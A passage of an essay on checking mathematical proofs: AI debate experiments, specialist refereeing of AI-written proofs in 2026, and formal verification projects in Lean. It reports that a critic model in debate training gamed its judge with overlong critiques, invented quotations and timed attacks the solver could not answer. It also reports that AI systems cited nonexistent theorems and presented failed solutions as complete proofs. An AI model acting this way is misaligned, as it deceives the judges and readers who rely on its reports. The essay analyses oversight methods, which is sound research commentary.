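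The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When it could write as much as it liked, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable. In a separate test, a critic with access to the correct answers during training learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge.

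Wells and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026 with different models and easier mathematics. Their solver became more accurate while the critic learned to attack correct solutions. In a two-round version, the critic first agreed with the solver, then attacked the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, and they discard its critiques after training because they want only a better solver. But people checking a proof need the objections themselves. Immerman's letter was useful because others could read it and see what was wrong with Deolalikar's logic.

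The DeepMind judge also had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem would have passed by that standard, because the theorem is true. An experiment closer to refereeing would use solutions in which someone has marked the faulty step. *FindTheFlaws* provides long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science and programming in which experts have identified the errors.

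Splitting a solution into parts did not reliably help the judge either. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to write in numbered steps, without a critic, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly. They suspect that the format diverted effort from the mathematics. Prover-estimator debate gives decomposition a larger role. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on it using long texts with checkable answers. They report that the incentives failed even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

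### How good is good enough?

Irving and Barnes agree that most of this work cannot show whether obfuscated arguments are a serious problem in practice. Commenting on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving added that researchers had not looked closely enough at the details of the problem because the experiments were too weak to detect it.

Suppose judges are right in 85 per cent of ordinary debates, but in only 80 per cent when a dishonest debater uses obfuscated arguments. An experimenter would need about 900 debates under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few people can afford that many debates between human experts, so experimenters choose short questions and quick judges, which leave little room for a long argument with a hidden flaw.

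Barnes wants experiments to test whether well-trained, informed judges who engage deeply with a few debates get the right answer with very high reliability. The current standard, beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin, requires so many examples that each has to be cheap and shallow. Under her standard, a small experiment can be informative. If judges were right in 20 debates out of 20, a true success rate below about 86 per cent would be unlikely. If they were wrong in five, the method would plainly not be ready, even if it had beaten consultancy.

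A weakness of her standard is that twenty successes mean little if the dishonest debaters were not trying hard or did not know the best tricks, and future AI systems may know tricks that no human debater does. The physics team partly addressed this by looking for the most devious strategies it could find. One strategy that worked repeatedly was enough to reject a set of rules, so the team did not need a large sample.

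Measuring small improvements like those Elasky and Kenton reported still requires large samples. Those experiments used models as judges, though, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that people and models respond differently. A gain measured with model judges may therefore be larger or smaller with human judges.

### What volunteers could do that these judges could not

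The people who checked Deolalikar's proof worked under almost none of these restrictions.

| Freedom | How mathematicians used it | Rule in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a part | Immerman went to the passage that used his own theorem | Ought gave judges a step, and debaters chose the disputed claim |
| Returning to the whole | Readers went back to the top level of Deolalikar's draft and found the double meaning | Ought's judges saw one step and its evidence |
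| Taking time | Katz spent two months on Wiles's manuscript | Relay players and physics judges had ten minutes |
| Explaining an objection | Immerman wrote a letter with a counterexample | Ought allowed short quotations, and DeepMind's critic at most 150 words |
| Staying silent | Readers ignored the parts outside their field | Most judges had to give a verdict, although Parrish and colleagues let theirs abstain |

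The experiments need some of these restrictions. If every judge could spend two months reading the whole argument, the results would not help with arguments too long for anyone to read. But an organiser could let judges abstain, or choose steps in their own field, without giving them more to read. Ought's ban on explanations was also optional, and because of it, an expert who had seen the flaw in the argument about the banned film could not point it out.

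Restoring the judges' view of the whole argument is harder. An organiser could give each judge a one-page outline along with their step, like the one Tao wanted from Deolalikar. The judges of the film reviews might then have seen what a subclaim was supposed to prove. But if the author writes the outline, they could leave out a structural flaw they wanted to hide.

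## Public checking of AI-written proofs in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs of new theorems faster than specialists could read them. In one project, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited specialists to referee every solution. In October, by contrast, OpenAI released several hundred papers at once and left most of the reading to anyone interested.

### First Proof in February and June

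First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. The mathematicians have solved the problems but not published the solutions, so an AI system cannot copy a proof from the internet. The first batch, in February, had ten problems with proofs of up to five pages. Anyone could try them for a week before the organisers released their own solutions, and nobody formally graded the attempts.

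Scientific American reported that experts questioned several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as they could read them. OpenAI had posted attempts at all ten problems and at first thought that six were probably correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said it no longer believed one of the six was likely to be correct, because of the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI had used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs, and for some problems its staff had picked the best of a few attempts, but it still posted the faulty proof.

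In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter test in June. They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams had built the other three by writing software that calls public models many times. About 30 specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee the 39 solutions (a technical fault prevented one system from answering one problem). At least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

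| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The referees counted an error as minor if they would trust any specialist to fix it and would not need to check the correction. By that standard, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. Momus may have done badly partly because of software faults that its team reported.

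### How the referees caught faulty solutions

Many of the AI solutions covered routine steps in great detail but the hardest step only briefly. In problem 8, ChatGPT explained the easy material clearly but covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited well-known works that did not help. Some of Greiffenhagen's interviewees start refereeing a paper by looking for the place where the author must overcome the known difficulty, and a referee who did this would find such a gap quickly.

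Other faults were in the citations. In its solution to problem 4, which came from Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer in a few lines. Guth's paper contains no such statement, and all three referees noticed. Someone who checked only the reasoning could have approved the solution, because the conclusion follows from the invented theorem. In problem 10, Momus invented a definition and cited a paper older than the concept it was defining. OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to prove or carefully cite every intermediate statement, but the referees found missing or wrong citations in nine of its ten solutions.

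Simple tests revealed some errors. The first page of Momus's solution to problem 4 contains two inequalities about four-dimensional boxes. Doubling every length multiplies the left side of each by 16 and the right side by 32, so neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size.

Problem 3 shows how referees used their knowledge of what ought to be difficult. Some coins have weights that add up to 1, and each lands heads with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. A value of 0.4 fails because, with three equal weights, at least two coins would have to land heads, which happens only about 35 per cent of the time. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it for every p up to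 1/3 might be as hard as fully settling a conjecture almost 40 years old.

ChatGPT's claimed proof for the whole range relied on two lemmas cited from published papers, but the papers did not contain them. The referees also noticed that a slightly weaker version of the first lemma would imply a form of another open conjecture, which is a warning sign under Lipton's version of the proves-too-much test. The UCLA system's proof relied on a similar lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. ProofCouncil's less ambitious answer passed. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, and also for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, which appears to be new.

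A few errors took a specialist to find. In problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ChatGPT cited a result as true everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that the exceptions have total probability zero. The problem's main difficulty lay in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate this mistake.

The referees could not always reach a clear verdict. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 cited two sources for a "fact" it used, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. Impagliazzo and Urquhart had objected to readers trying to fill such gaps in 2010, when readers of Deolalikar's draft tried to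 supply what he had left out.

Each of ChatGPT's attempts cost about $12 to produce, and then at least two specialists had to read it. The organisers could manage this because they had only 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. They had also chosen problems whose answers they knew, so a referee could compare a solution with a correct proof. Readers of a new result have no such limit on how much there is to check, and no known proof to compare it with.

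### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of results in an online repository. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that an internal model produced them, mostly from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

Published totals differ, partly because the accounts count different things. The table combines figures from Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, and a newsletter, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). It also uses Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London.

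| Count | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 722 | Papers released on 6 October | Retraction Watch |
| 719 | Papers used as the total after three withdrawals | Signal Desk |
| 372 | Problems the papers address | Retraction Watch |
| 377 | Results | Torres |
| 300 | Main results with formal proofs, according to OpenAI | Signal Desk |
| 290 | Theorems that come with some Lean code | Xena |
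| About 38 | Theorems among those 290 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem | Xena |

There are about twice as many papers as results because OpenAI often wrote more than one paper about a problem. The difference between 372 and 377 may be because some problems led to more than one result. Signal Desk calculated its figure of 42 per cent formalised by dividing 300 results by 719 papers. If each of the 300 is a separate result, closer to 80 per cent of the results have been formalised.

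A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem, though readers could easily assume that it does. Subtracting Buzzard's 38 cases from his 290 leaves about 252 theorems whose code at least states the main claim. One of the 38 papers claims to prove every case of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered the full conjecture, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

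Even when the code proves the right theorem, it may not support the written proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the formal proof of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow did not correspond to the written one. In such cases the theorem can be correct while the written proof contains a mistake, so anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof still has to check it.

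OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error (a plus confused with a minus). The mistake invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. A sign error is a local flaw, and Lean's kernel would reject a step that depended on one. By 8 October OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen other papers.

The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only the errors found on the first day, so the error rate may still be above half a per cent. Counting papers can also exaggerate how much independent evidence there is. One mistake led to all three withdrawals, and checking either of the two dependent papers in isolation might not have revealed it.

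### A human proof and AI-assisted readers

On 20 November 2026, people used AI models to check a long proof that a person had written. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo with a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis from the zeta function to a family of related functions. Earlier that day, Alpöge had released a formal proof of the same hypothesis, made with Claude.

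Masullo said the work had taken twelve years of effort, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Masullo had not used AI. Brian Conrad, who had followed the dispute over Mochizuki's papers, had been reading the draft closely for months and had given Masullo extensive feedback. Vakil said the draft was looking good so far. He had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it and show it to more people before announcing it. Instead, he released it as it was and asked readers to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

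About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models. Three days after that, Torres still described these as reported problems rather than confirmed errors. News of a possible proof continued to spread, and Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* ("Another mathematician might have proved the Riemann hypothesis", 2026) appeared the day after the draft. Until a specialist confirms that a step fails, or Masullo answers the objections, his draft is best treated as a claimed proof with open objections. Alpöge's formal proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but not whether Masullo's argument works.

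The speed of the reports is still striking, since Conrad is an expert in number theory and had months to find errors. The AI models may have found some that he missed, perhaps because they could go through all 940 pages without getting tired. But Masullo was still incorporating Conrad's corrections, so Conrad may have already known about some of the problems. Others may have been small gaps or mistakes by the models. Reports from several people are stronger evidence if their models pointed to the same step for the same reason, unless the models tend to make the same mistakes.

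### How much an AI model's objection is worth

An AI reader can miss a real error or invent one. The critics that invented errors in the debate experiments earned rewards for winning, whereas someone who asks a model to check a proof usually wants an accurate report. But a model asked to find problems may still be biased toward reporting some, much as a referee might be reluctant to return an empty report.

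Suppose a model wrongly objects to one page in a hundred and has a 50 per cent chance of noticing any fatal flaw. On a 940-page draft with one fatal flaw, it will raise about nine false objections and, half the time, the correct one. On average, only about one objection in twenty is correct. If a specialist needs an hour to judge each objection, the whole list takes about ten hours, while reading the draft would take months. A model can therefore save a lot of time even if most of its objections are wrong, as long as someone competent examines them.

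Using the same model to approve a proof is riskier. If a draft has a 50 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw and specialists dismiss all of the model's objections, that chance falls only to one in three. These figures are invented for illustration, and real rates will depend on the model, the subject and how well the author writes.

First Proof's June results offer some indirect evidence about AI checking. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but added further steps, including attempts to check citations. ProofCouncil produced passing answers to six problems, one more than ChatGPT alone, and did at least as well as ChatGPT on every problem it answered. The UCLA system passed on five, the same number as ChatGPT, at about 41 times the cost. Extra computation can therefore improve a proof, but both systems still missed serious citation errors, so a system's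 own checks do not replace an outside reader.

In at least five of the 22 solutions that did not pass, the AI system wrote that it had not fully solved the problem. This saves referees time, because they can decide at once whether a partial result is worth reading. But in one of those five, Momus described its answer to problem 9 as partial at the start, then wrote most of it as if it were complete. ChatGPT presented its faulty solution to problem 5 as a full proof, so readers could not rely on the systems to report their failures.

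### Too few readers

Signal Desk reports that more than three dozen mathematicians described the October release to The Verge, using words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". Refereeing the 722 papers would take roughly 6,500 hours with one referee per paper, assuming nine hours each, the middle of the average range that Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave. With two referees per paper, the minimum in First Proof's June test, it would take about 13,000 hours. Thousands of mathematicians could share this work, but only a few can judge any particular paper, and they already have other people's papers to referee.

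Mathematicians usually post new papers on the preprint server arXiv. On 1 October, shortly before the release, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to post all of OpenAI's papers. The limit may encourage authors to choose their best work, but it does not add readers. It also applies equally to careful and careless papers, and authors can publish elsewhere, as OpenAI did with its own repository.

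AI systems' writing style makes their proofs slower to read. In June, one referee approved the UCLA system's solution to problem 6 but said its technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated that they were difficult to check line by line. Another said that ChatGPT's correct solution to the same problem followed the human strategy but had the underlying ideas "stripped out". In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted, on a social network for mathematicians, someone who complained that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts. That person said the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had got a better-written version of one paper simply by asking Claude, and asked why OpenAI had not done the same.

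OpenAI has accepted part of the criticism. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it said it had drawn on recommendations from an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, and it promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. In August, after complaints that its publicity had ignored earlier human work on another problem, a spokesperson told Scientific American that OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of its results and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. Withdrawing three papers within a day is consistent with taking responsibility for correctness. But human mathematicians are also expected to explain their proofs, and in October OpenAI left much of the explaining to its readers.

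Proof assistants have made it easier to publish a proof before explaining it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observed in September that mathematicians were starting to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a proof that people could follow. For example, Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster verified an AI-written proof about fluid equations in Lean a week after obtaining it. They then spent more than two weeks trying to make it readable, and Buckmaster was still unhappy with the presentation when they released it.

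Some critics think an unreadable proof fails at its main purpose. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians value proofs because experts can understand them, share them and check them without trusting the author. They also say AI companies' announcements have bypassed the community's usual review. Their argument is strongest for readers who want to learn from a proof or adapt its method. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true may reasonably accept a formal proof that nobody understands, if people have checked the statement.

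Authors can also do much of the reading before they publish. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the lowest total weight. Aaronson reported on his blog that they credited an AI model with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. Other specialists could then start from a paper that the three had already worked through and were prepared to defend.

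## Formal verification as a project for many people

Formal verification lets people accept a long proof without reading it, because a program checks the steps. Until 2025, people had to write most of each formal proof themselves, and the largest projects needed teams. Several of these teams succeeded by dividing a long argument among contributors who often did not understand the whole. Oversight by decomposition is supposed to work in much the same way.

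### What a proof assistant checks

The author of a formal proof writes definitions, a statement and a proof term. Each definition builds a new concept out of earlier ones. The proof term is an expression that records exactly how the statement follows from axioms and earlier theorems. The kernel works out what the term proves, compares the result with the statement, and accepts or rejects it. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

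```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for every whole number n, there is a k such that n + n = 2k. The second line is the proof term, which uses n as the k and proves the equation by swapping the two sides of the library theorem 2 × n = n + n. The kernel would have rejected the term if it had used n + 1 instead, because the theorem does not prove that n + n = 2(n + 1).

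Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has to check that the first line means what it should, but can skip the second. They don't have to confirm that the cited theorem exists, that its conditions hold or that the argument isn't circular. First Proof's referees had to check these things by hand.

For longer proofs, authors mostly write commands called tactics, which search for a suitable term. A bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams et al., 2015) reports that the kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is only a few hundred lines long, with ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. Specialists can study such a short program closely, although kernels occasionally have bugs.

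### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges, in a pyramid that fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They reduced the problem to one ball and its near neighbours, and had a computer list about 5,000 ways those neighbours might be arranged in a counterexample. Further calculations ruled out each one.

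The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* quotes a foreword in which another journal's editors recalled that the referees did most of the work in a three-year seminar in Budapest. The referees found the claims they examined in detail to be essentially correct, but the code with its inputs and outputs took up three gigabytes, too much to inspect line by line. They reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify it, then or later, because they had run out of energy.

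The editor Robert MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees might have finished checking the proof if the manuscript had been clearer. Hales and Ferguson had submitted a set of papers that resembled lab reports, with notation and definitions that varied slightly between papers. The proof did not appear in full until 2006.

In January 2003, having given up on referees, Hales launched Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. It finished in August 2014, and 22 people signed the official account. The main groups were in Munich, Pittsburgh and Hanoi. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, estimates that the project took 20 work-years, and the proof is about half a million lines long. Checking one set of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

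The project corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the original proof of the main estimate, the hardest part of the text. The twelve referees were right that the theorem was true, but they had spent years reading the proof without reporting this error.

Flyspeck verified a different proof from the 1998 one. Hales rewrote the argument around a new way of dividing up space, which Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007, because the original argument was becoming alarmingly long as he spelled it out. The formal proof therefore confirms the theorem but not the correctness of the papers that the referees read.

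### Two meanings of "planar"

Flyspeck also had a problem much like the double meaning in Deolalikar's draft. The patterns of neighbours are planar networks, meaning one can draw them on paper without lines crossing. The Munich group verified the list of patterns in a different proof assistant, Isabelle. It defined a planar network as anything a certain drawing procedure can produce, but the rest of the project used a definition based on Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of points, lines and regions in the drawing.

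Both groups could have written "planar" in an informal paper without anyone noticing that their definitions differed. But a formal proof cannot use a theorem about one definition where the other is required, so the team had to write a proof connecting the two. Hales remembers this work as very unpleasant.

The connection to the Munich proof was the one exception. Moving that proof into HOL Light was impractical, so the team translated its final statement by hand and assumed it in HOL Light without proof. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the whole project. It involves only copying, with no mathematical reasoning, but no kernel checked that the two versions match.

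### Scholze's doubt

In December 2020, Peter Scholze, one of Mochizuki's critics, used *Liquid tensor experiment* to challenge others to formalise a proof that he and Dustin Clausen had written. The two had developed condensed mathematics, which is meant to replace topological spaces, the usual framework for studying continuity. Condensed mathematics could be useful for analysis with real numbers only if the theorem in question, which concerns "liquid" vector spaces, was true.

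He gave several reasons. For a theorem this important, he wrote, "being 99.9% sure is not enough". He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, and thought nobody else had dared to look at its details. Study groups around the world had worked through condensed mathematics but, as far as he knew, had all stopped before this theorem. Other mathematicians would use it as a black box, so an error might never come to light. He also knew he could be persuasive when he was wrong. Some top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of another conjecture, and that proof turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

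Scholze made the challenge public partly because Johan Commelin, who later led the work with Adam Topaz, had asked him to. Commelin told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he could imagine spending two years on the check and then being told by everyone that they already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. If Scholze had not said openly that he was unsure of the proof, his reputation could have discouraged people from checking it, as Voevodsky's reputation had with his own work.

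Commelin began with Theorem 9.4, the technical step that worried Scholze most. Just stating it in Lean took a month, as Commelin (2023) recalled in a talk. He then opened the project to the public, and about 15 people contributed. They finished Theorem 9.4 by June 2021 and the full theorem on 14 July 2022, according to a blog post by Commelin (2022). That step took about six months and the rest took another year. Contributors to a formal proof have to supply even the standard material that a human referee can accept without checking.

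The theorem was correct, and Scholze learned why the proof had been so hard to check. He said he had been unable to keep all its objects in his "RAM", and suspected that readers had the same trouble. He also came to see that its key step turns a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the integers, which the original proof had not made clear even to him.

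### Three weeks for the Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture

In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. It concerns a set A of n-bit strings, added digit by digit without carrying, so that 011 + 110 = 101. Let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. If A is closed under addition, A + A is no larger than A. They showed that a set that is nearly closed in this sense also has a simple structure. *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture* states that if A + A is at most K times as large as A, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a closed set no larger than A are enough to cover A. For K = 2, the bound is 8,192 copies, however large A is.

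Tao organised a Lean project to formalise the proof, and volunteers completed it in about three weeks. Few people doubted the theorem, and the project was meant to show that a team could formalise new research almost as soon as it appeared. Tao's fame helped attract volunteers, and the proof was short and elementary enough for him to write most of the plan in advance.

He wrote the plan as a blueprint, a readable outline that breaks the proof into small lemmas, links each to its formal statement, and shows which lemmas depend on which. Patrick Massot wrote the blueprint software, which the liquid tensor project had also used. Contributors picked a lemma whose proof was missing and filled it in. One contributor could prove a lemma about covering sets without waiting for anyone else, while another derived the conjecture from the main technical theorem, a step that takes about a page on paper,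 before that theorem had a formal proof.

Tao (2023) remarked during the project on how much this separated the contributors' jobs. Someone could prove a lemma in Lean without fully understanding the whole argument, while someone who understood the argument could work on the blueprint without knowing Lean. People from different backgrounds could also discuss a specific step productively because they had its exact statement in front of them.

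### Why the joins hold

A contributor can work on one lemma because its formal statement specifies exactly what they may assume and what they must prove. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) describes how this worked in the liquid tensor project. A coordinator stated a result and put "sorry" in place of its proof. Lean accepts "sorry" as a temporary placeholder, so others could use the result while somebody else worked on the proof. Commelin and Topaz call each placeholder a debt, and Lean tracks those that remain.

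This prevents several failures of earlier attempts to divide the work. Gorenstein could announce that the classification of finite simple groups was complete while Mason's part was missing, but a formal proof with a missing part still contains a "sorry". Ought's judges accepted false claims because they overlooked missing evidence, whereas the kernel rejects an inference that lacks a premise. Each of the six reviewers of Wiles's manuscript had to be competent and careful, because nobody could confirm their approval without repeating the work, but in a blueprint project it does not matter who proves a lemma or whether anyone trusts them.

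Definitions can shift between the parts of an informal manuscript without anyone noticing. Commelin and Topaz give the example of an old book on integration in which "smooth" means that a function has a continuous first derivative, while modern readers usually expect derivatives of every order. Assumptions also get lost, as when an author assumes throughout Section 2 that a group is infinite, then moves a lemma to Section 3, where that assumption no longer applies. Authors even cite the proof of a lemma instead of the lemma, because the proof establishes more than the lemma states. A referee who has only one section can't reliably notice these problems.

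Lean shows which proofs break when a definition changes. Partway through the liquid tensor project, the team had to generalise a construction called Ext from single objects to whole sequences of them. Lean flagged every proof that broke because it relied on the details of the old version. Proofs that used only Ext's stated properties still worked.

Someone still has to understand the whole argument, and with a blueprint that work falls mainly to the people who choose the lemmas. About two weeks into the project, Tao (2023) wrote that the blueprint mattered as much as the Lean code, and that a larger project would need a significant group of people to develop it. The method also depends on exact definitions. Nobody could write these for the claim that a film critic was excited about a film's politics, so a blueprint is a poor model for most of the questions that oversight by decomposition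 is meant to handle.

### What formalisation costs

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed an early proof assistant. The text of the Kepler proof is about 300 pages, or 12,000 lines at 40 lines a page. The formal proof is half a million lines, so the factor is about 40. This figure is rough because some of the formal lines verify computer calculations that the text doesn't spell out.

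While people wrote the proofs, the factor was a fair guide to how much work a proof took. Flyspeck's 20 work-years come to about 100 lines per person per working day. In 2026 AI systems made the factor unreliable as a guide to work. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced on 4 September, has 13 million lines, which AI wrote in 11 days, at more than a million lines a day. The proof follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, and Xena's *FLT* describes how it overtook Kevin Buzzard's project, which was formalising a more modern proof.

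AI-written formal proofs tend to be long. Even if the informal proof of Fermat's theorem filled 1,000 pages with all its background, the formal proof would be over 300 times as long. A reader of Computational Complexity reported that some AI-written formal proofs about Turing machines, a simple model of a computer, were around 1,000 times as long as the informal versions. Some of the length is padding. Pruning cut an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

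The extra length matters little to someone who only needs to know whether the kernel accepts the proof, but it matters more to people who want to reuse the proof or keep it working when the software changes. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, less than a fifth of the length of the Fermat proof, but it contains nearly 300,000 theorems that others can cite. More than 700 people have contributed to it.

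Small groups can now use AI to formalise their own papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) recalls that this was difficult in February and that the code was very poor. He and a colleague still had two of their joint papers in Lean within a month, and by November the work was much easier and the code much better. More than a dozen people in his field have now verified papers this way. Taylor considers himself a weak programmer, but says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that the AI had formalised his papers correctly. He still thinks that formalising by hand, to Mathlib's standard, gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem.

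Blueprints remained useful when AI systems took over the proving, as happened with the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Volunteers had been working through a blueprint for it at weekends, and workshop participants finished it in five days in June 2025, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. That September the company Math Inc. announced that its AI agent, Gauss, had formalised a stronger version. In an online discussion recorded under Poiroux and Rute (2025), Auguste Poiroux said that people had written the blueprint and that, when Gauss got stuck on a result, people rewrote its statement or informal proof.

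## Checking a machine-written formal proof: the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. He had made it with Claude and posted no paper with it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages. Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to post such "slop", and he wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

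The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ(s), a function of a complex number s that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2. Alpöge's files also prove the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each number is 4 more than the last. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's release note at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In the note, Alpöge recalls guiding Claude from a simplified problem to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

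### From release to certification

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks Andrew Sutherland ran at MIT that day with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The last time listed in the table comes from the communities' announcement.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | All 175,187 files have compiled without errors |
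| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel has accepted every file in a second pass |
| 19:05 | The checker nanoda accepts the whole proof |
| 21:19 | The checker con-leche accepts the whole proof and confirms that the five main theorems are the intended ones |
| About 21:55 | The checker lean4lean has accepted every file |
| 21 November, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |

Nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean are separate programs that do the same job as Lean's kernel. Torres names Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon, co-author of the network model of mathematical belief, as the next person to compile the code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a complete check that finished on 21 November on computers at the University of Waterloo.

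The certificate came out before all the checking runs had finished. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked an exported copy of the proof. But Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, found that in the publicly documented runs the official kernel was still checking that copy on the morning of 22 November. Kevin Buzzard had said he was waiting for one of the other unfinished runs. The delay probably mattered little, because the official kernel had already accepted every compiled file on the first evening.

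Eight days before the release, Buzzard had posted on Xena four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? The communities organised their certificate around these questions.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

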